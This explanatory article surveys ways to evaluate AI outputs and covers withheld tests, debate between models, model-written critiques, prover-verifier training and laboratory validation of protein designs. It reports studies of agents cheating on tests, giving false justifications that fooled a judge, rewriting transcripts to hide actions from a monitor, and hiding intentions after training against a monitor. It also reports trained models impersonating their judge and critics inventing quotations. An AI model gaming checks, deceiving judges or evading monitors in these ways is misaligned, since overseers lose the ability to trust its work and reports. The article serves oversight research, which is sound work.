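Developers can set aside some tests, rubrics or judges and never use them as a reward. Suppose training raises a model's pass rate from 60% to 80% on the training tests but only from 60% to 65% on withheld tests of similar difficulty. Most of the gain is then specific to the training tests. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) withholds a judge from training. Every 20 training steps, this judge, a stronger model from another family, regrades the responses to a separate set of questions, and the researchers track how many criteria the training judge marks as met but the stronger judge does not.

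A standard withheld from training is useful only if it can catch errors that the training check misses. A second set of tests written by the same programmer may omit the same unusual inputs. The standard also becomes less useful if developers repeatedly use it to choose between versions of a model, because they will tend to pick versions that happen to do well on it.

Hiding tests from an agent while it works is a different precaution from withholding them from training. When Zhong and colleagues hid the tests, cheating rates fell to near zero, but performance on the original tasks fell too. Giving models read-only access restored that performance but did not prevent every shortcut. If a hidden test supplies the training reward, the model can still learn over many attempts what passes, without ever reading the test.

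Other methods change the rubric itself. Rubric Dropout removes a random selection of criteria at each training step, so the rubric the model optimises against keeps changing. *RubricArmor* (2026) tries to repair faults in the rubric before training. Neither method replaces an independent test of the finished model.

### Fresh labels after each round

People can label new outputs after each round of training to check whether the judge's earlier error rates still hold. In the earlier example, a random sample of 250 outputs would contain about 100 incorrect ones. If the judge accepted 35 of those, the 95% interval for its false positive rate would run from about 26% to 44%, which excludes the old rate of 20%. Labelling only accepted outputs takes less work and directly measures the share of them that are correct, but it cannot show whether the judge has begun to reject more correct outputs.

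The labellers need enough time and evidence to find the errors, since training may also have made the wrong outputs more convincing to people. Old labels would not show this change, because they describe outputs the model no longer produces.

Mahmoud and colleagues also tried a signal that needs no new labels. They had the model write responses with the rubric in its prompt, then compared the probability it gave those responses with and without the rubric. When the difference stopped shrinking, the panel's scores had usually stopped rising (correlations of 0.91 to 0.97). The signal can indicate when to stop training, but not how many answers are correct.

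### Comparing independent checks

In Ghosh's experiments, a model judge reviewed the agents' work, and a separate program applied fixed rules to a record the agents could not edit. The judge caught all 55 cheating runs by the Claude 5.5 models, so the rules, which caught 27, added no detections. The judge and the rules each flagged 5 of 202 honest runs. The record matters more if an agent can alter the transcript that the judge reads. In Ghosh's scripted example, rewriting the transcript hid two actions from a simple stand-in for a judge, but the record preserved them.

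Those 55 cases were unusually easy to recognise because the agents had not tried to disguise them. On ImpossibleBench in 2025, model judges caught 86–89% of the cheating on LiveCodeBench tasks but only 42–65% on SWE-bench tasks. In one case, Claude Opus 4.1 claimed that code contradicting the task was needed for backward compatibility, and the judge accepted the explanation.

Asking the agent is another simple check. When Ghosh asked for a final report, the agents disclosed the special case in all 55 runs. Without that request, Sonnet and Opus had mentioned it in none of their 52 runs. These reports earned no reward, so the agents gained nothing by leaving the special case out. Ghosh cites earlier research in which models trained too hard against a monitor learned to hide their intentions while continuing to exploit the tests.

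## How can outputs be judged when no assessor could do the task?

When experts write the answer key, a model that is more accurate than they are loses marks wherever it correctly disagrees with them. Suppose the experts are wrong on 10 of 100 questions. A model that answers all 100 correctly scores 90%, while a model that gives the same answers as the experts, including the 10 wrong ones, scores 100%. Huyen compares evaluating a model that is better than the experts to a student marking the teacher's solution.

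Sometimes experts cannot reach a verdict. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) gives the example of an AI agent that carries out a whole research project in quantitative social science. Evaluating the project requires some human judgement, but even an expert would find it very hard to judge all of its output directly.

### What makes an output correct if experts cannot tell?

One answer is that an output is correct if it matches the facts, whatever anyone believes. A large number is either prime or not, even if nobody has found out which. On this view, a model can be right when every expert disagrees with it, but this standard gives no way to tell when that has happened. It also works badly for tasks like judging which of two essays is better, where the answer may depend on what readers value.

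Another answer is that an output is correct if assessors would accept it after seeing all the relevant information and thinking about it for as long as they needed. This definition covers essays and policy advice, and it allows for mistakes by real experts. But nobody can run that test, so people have to guess its result. Well-informed assessors with different values might still disagree. And if the relevant information includes the right answer, the definition is circular.

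Assessors can also judge an output's correctness by what happens when somebody uses it. Huyen recommends this standard wherever it is practical, and points out that a result can be easier to judge than the steps towards it. Anyone who knows the rules of chess can see who won a game, but only a strong player can judge a single move. However, results can take years to arrive, and they depend partly on luck. A patient may die even if the doctor chose the best available treatment.

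In practice, the last two answers are more useful for finding out what is correct than for defining it. Debates, critiques and checkable explanations are meant to bring a real assessor's verdict closer to that of a fully informed one, while laboratory tests rely on results. A formal theorem needs neither, because a proof checker can verify a proof even if no mathematician could have found it.

### How debate is supposed to work

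In 2018 Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed that two equally capable models argue about an answer in front of a weaker judge. The debaters should narrow their disagreement until it concerns something the judge can check.

Suppose two models disagree about the sum of 1,000 numbers, and the judge has time to look up only one of them.

1. The model with the wrong total gives a subtotal for each half of the list.
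2. If the subtotals add up to the wrong total, at least one of them must be wrong. The other model points to it.
3. The first model divides that half in the same way.
4. After at most ten divisions, the models disagree about a single number, and the judge looks it up.

The judge can settle the dispute without adding anything up, as long as the honest model can find the wrong half each time. A long argument about economics may not divide so neatly, and may contain a flaw neither model can find. Two copies of a model can also share a mistake, and then neither will point it out. Debate therefore works only if false claims are easier to expose than to defend.

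### Debates about a story the judge has not read

Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, tested a simpler version in which the judge reads the whole debate. Two copies of GPT-4-Turbo debated questions from QuALITY about science fiction stories, one arguing for the right answer and the other for a tempting wrong one. The debaters could read the story, but the judge could not. Each debate had three rounds, with up to 150 words per argument, and a program marked which quotations appeared in the story.

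The main comparison was with consultancy, in which a single model argues for one answer and the judge asks it questions. The researchers assigned the consultant the wrong answer half the time.

| What the judge had | Human judges | Model judges |
|---|---|---|
| Question and two answers only | 60% | 48% |
| Consultancy | 78% | 54% |
| Debate | 88% | 76% |

Khan and colleagues also made the models more persuasive, for instance by generating several arguments and keeping the one a preference model rated highest. When the judges were also models, this made them more accurate in debates but less accurate in consultancy. Being more persuasive therefore helped the debater arguing for the right answer more than it helped the opponent, which is good evidence for the assumption behind debate, at least on these stories.

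The verified quotations were essential because, as Khan and colleagues acknowledge, a debater without them could invent a different story in which the wrong answer was right. The judges also started without the evidence they needed, so part of the gain came from the debaters finding it for them.

Consultancy is also a harsh comparison, because the consultant is told to defend the wrong answer half the time. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) observes that a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer is in a similar position to the judge in consultancy. But an ordinary assistant isn't given that instruction, so the 78% is not an estimate of how well its users do.

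### Debates when the judge can see everything

Results from other debate experiments are mixed. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reviews several of them. In 2022, short debates did not help judges answer QuALITY questions. A 2024 study found that when judges could see all the information the debaters had, they did not consistently do better with debate than when answering alone.

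In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) studied when debate helps. A strong model solved a programming problem or a visual logic puzzle and argued for its solution. A critic, the same model in another role, then agreed or disagreed. A weaker judge saw the problem, the solution and the arguments. The researchers did not assign either debater a position to defend.

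Adding the critic improved the judge's verdicts in three of five pairings of debater and judge, including Claude Opus 4.6 judged by Opus 4.5. In those three, the false positive rate fell by 7 to 10 percentage points and the false negative rate hardly changed. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge at recognising wrong solutions. The judge also checked the solution much less often once it had the critic's opinion to summarise. Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, but developers can easily test both conditions before they rely on a debate. A single critique gave most of the benefit, and further rebuttals made no measurable difference.

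Carro and colleagues tested debate on people. Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides of questions about little-known developments in science and technology, and participants answered before and after reading the debate. The researchers arranged for about half the participants to start with a false belief about the general topic. Debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while consultancy left it roughly unchanged (51.3% before, 48.8% after).

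The gain is encouraging, but the final accuracy is low. The percentages match 38 and 53 right answers out of 92. The 95% interval for accuracy after the debate is therefore about 47% to 68%, so the participants were not clearly better than guessing between the two answers. Combining several people's answers by majority vote raised accuracy after the debate to 62.5%, but letting people discuss the debate did not improve accuracy.

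Model judges varied more. When they were given no prior belief, GPT-5.2 improved from 85% to 90%, while the small model Gemma 3 4B fell from 72% to 48%.

A debate can mislead even if both sides tell the truth. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) warns that the framing of truthful evidence can affect how a judge interprets it. "Nine in ten patients survive this operation" and "one in ten patients dies" report the same fact but may lead to different decisions. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) has models work together to isolate a point the judge can verify, instead of competing to win, and reports that judge accuracy improved by 12.9% on average.

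### Using debate as a training reward

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a critic could stop a model from learning to exploit the judge that rewards it. The researchers trained a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash on contest-style mathematics, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as the judge. In one setup, the judge saw only the solution. In the other, the model also played a critic, which received a higher reward when the judge rejected the solution. The researchers used the recorded answers to measure accuracy but not to determine rewards in either setup.

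Without the critic, accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then fell while the reward kept rising. Late in training, almost every solution contained comments impersonating the judge or another participant. With the critic, accuracy peaked at 74.7% and stayed close to that level. Training on the recorded answers reached 77.3%. The critic's prevention of the later decline matters more than the slightly higher peak when developers have no answer key for deciding when to stop training.

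However, the critic also learned to exploit the judge. Before the researchers set a word limit, its critiques became much longer and it won on almost every problem. Against a deliberately weakened judge, it invented quotations from the solution even under the limit. Kenton and colleagues think debaters will exploit the judge unless developers restrict them.

A further experiment gives reason to doubt that the truth is easy to defend. The researchers rewarded a critic for convincing the judge of the correct verdict, whether the solution was right or wrong. The critic learned slowly, although another version had learned to classify the solutions accurately. A model can therefore recognise an error and still fail to convince a weaker judge of it.

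### Critiques written by models

A critique is simpler than a debate. At OpenAI, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, paid contractors to insert subtle faults into code written by ChatGPT and describe each one. The researchers then trained CriticGPT, a model from the GPT-4 family, to write critiques that people rated highly. It caught substantially more of the inserted faults than contractors who reviewed the code without help, spending a median of about 50 minutes on each example. On code with naturally occurring errors, people preferred the model's critiques to human ones in 63% of cases.

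CriticGPT also reported faults that did not exist. Contractors who edited its critiques caught about as many faults as the model did alone and made fewer false reports.

Critiques can help if a fault is easier to confirm than to find. If somebody points out that a program fails when a list is empty, a reviewer can try an empty list in seconds. Audit-then-score, in which specialists compare competing evidence about a claim, relies on the same advantage. This advantage disappears when the fault involves many parts of a program or the reviewer lacks the knowledge to check it. Suppose 10 of 100 programs are faulty, and a critic reports a fault in 9 of the faulty programs and 30 of the 90 sound ones. A reviewer who believes every report will reject 30 sound programs along with the 9 faulty ones.

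McAleese and colleagues also ran the critic on ChatGPT training answers that one person had rated "flawless". In 24% of the cases where it reported a problem, a second person agreed that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. Without critiques, second raters marked down 6% of "flawless" answers to a similar extent. The critic probably drew attention to real errors, but the comparison exaggerates how much it helped reviewers, because the 24% covers only answers where it reported a problem. Some reviewers may also have accepted false reports.

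### Training models to write checkable explanations

Instead of helping the assessor, developers can train the model to explain its answers more clearly. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) showed why this might be necessary. They trained a model on school mathematics, rewarding only correct answers. Its solutions became longer and eventually almost unintelligible, though the answers were still correct. People had 45 seconds to judge each solution. According to OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), they made nearly twice as many errors on these solutions as on solutions from a less heavily trained model.

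The researchers then added a much smaller model, the verifier, and repeated the following steps:

1. The verifier learns to predict which solutions are correct, using problems with known answers.
2. The larger model, the prover, writes solutions in two roles. In the helpful role, it earns a reward for correct solutions that convince the verifier. In the sneaky role, it earns one for incorrect solutions that do.
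3. The new solutions, including the deceptive ones, become part of the verifier's training data for the next round.

The verifier became harder to fool, and people judged the final helpful solutions as accurately as those from before the training. But the model gained only about half as much accuracy as it did when trained for correctness alone, a loss researchers call the legibility tax. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) puts accuracy at about 60% with this training and 80% with training for correctness alone.

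The method assumes that explanations that are easier for a small model to check are also easier for people to check. The human results support this for school mathematics. A pilot study also suggested that people found sneaky solutions from later rounds harder to detect, but it had design flaws. Training produced poorly legible solutions when the verifier was extremely small or as large as the prover. Because the training needs known answers, its use on harder problems depends on whether the clearer style carries over to them, which Kirchner and colleagues did not test.

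Kim and Lee tried to make solutions checkable without losing accuracy by training one model to solve the problem and another to rewrite the solution. In their experiment with small models, the solver was 57.0% accurate and the rewritten solutions 56.9%, compared with 22.3% for a single model trained to do both. They did not test whether people found the rewritten solutions easier to check. The second model also learns to keep the solver's answer even when it is wrong, so its explanations are useful only if they make such errors visible.

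### Testing proteins in the laboratory

An assessor does not need to follow a model's reasoning if an experiment can test the result. Even a specialist cannot reliably tell from a protein's sequence whether it will bind to a chosen target, but a laboratory can make the protein and measure its binding.

Anthropic ran such a test in 2026 with Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Mythos Preview. The models worked on 16 targets without human input in any design decision, and two outside laboratories made every design exactly as delivered. Measurements were interpretable for 15 targets, and Claude had designed binders for 14 of them. eWeek's *Anthropic Says Claude Designed Protein Binders Validated in Lab Tests* (2026) counts 1,320 designs across the 15 targets. Adaptyv Bio, one of the laboratories, concluded that the models matched or exceeded human experts on many tasks. An answer key written by those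 experts could not have shown that the models exceeded them.

These tests cost money even when a design fails. Suppose 11% of designs bind and the outcomes are independent. A laboratory then needs to test about nine designs on average to find one binder, and 26 for a 95% chance of finding at least one. At a hypothetical price of $200 per design, one binder costs about $1,800 on average. To reliably distinguish a model with an 11% success rate from one with a 15% rate, the laboratory would need to test about 1,100 designs from each, for a total of about $440,000.

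Automation can reduce these costs. OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* describes a project with Ginkgo Bioworks in which GPT-5 proposed experiments for an automated laboratory and cut the cost of producing a protein by 40%. The team chose a protein that glows green because the glow gives a quick, clear signal. OpenAI's Joy Jiao told Scientific American that designing the best experiment is a "hard-hard problem" because solutions are hard both to produce and to verify.

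### Questions without a timely outcome

If the specification requires only that a protein bind to its target, a protein that does so meets it. A protein meant as a medicine also has to be safe and improve patients' health, which takes years of trials to establish. Researchers can use an earlier sign, such as whether a tumour shrinks, but a treatment can shrink tumours without helping patients live longer.

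Other outcomes never become fully visible. If a central bank follows a model's advice to raise interest rates, nobody can observe what would have happened if it had left them alone. No future event will settle why the Roman Republic fell. A mistake in a plan to contain a dangerous virus would be exposed by the disaster the plan is supposed to prevent. A forecaster's accuracy becomes clear only over many forecasts, because a dry year does not refute a forecast that gave a 70% chance of flooding.

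Huyen warns that developing AI only for tasks with measurable results is like looking for a lost key only under the lamp post. Debate and critiques are meant for tasks whose results are hard to measure, but the experiments that test these methods need questions with known answers. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that on questions without a clear right answer, a judge may find it much harder to tell a persuasive argument from a sound one.
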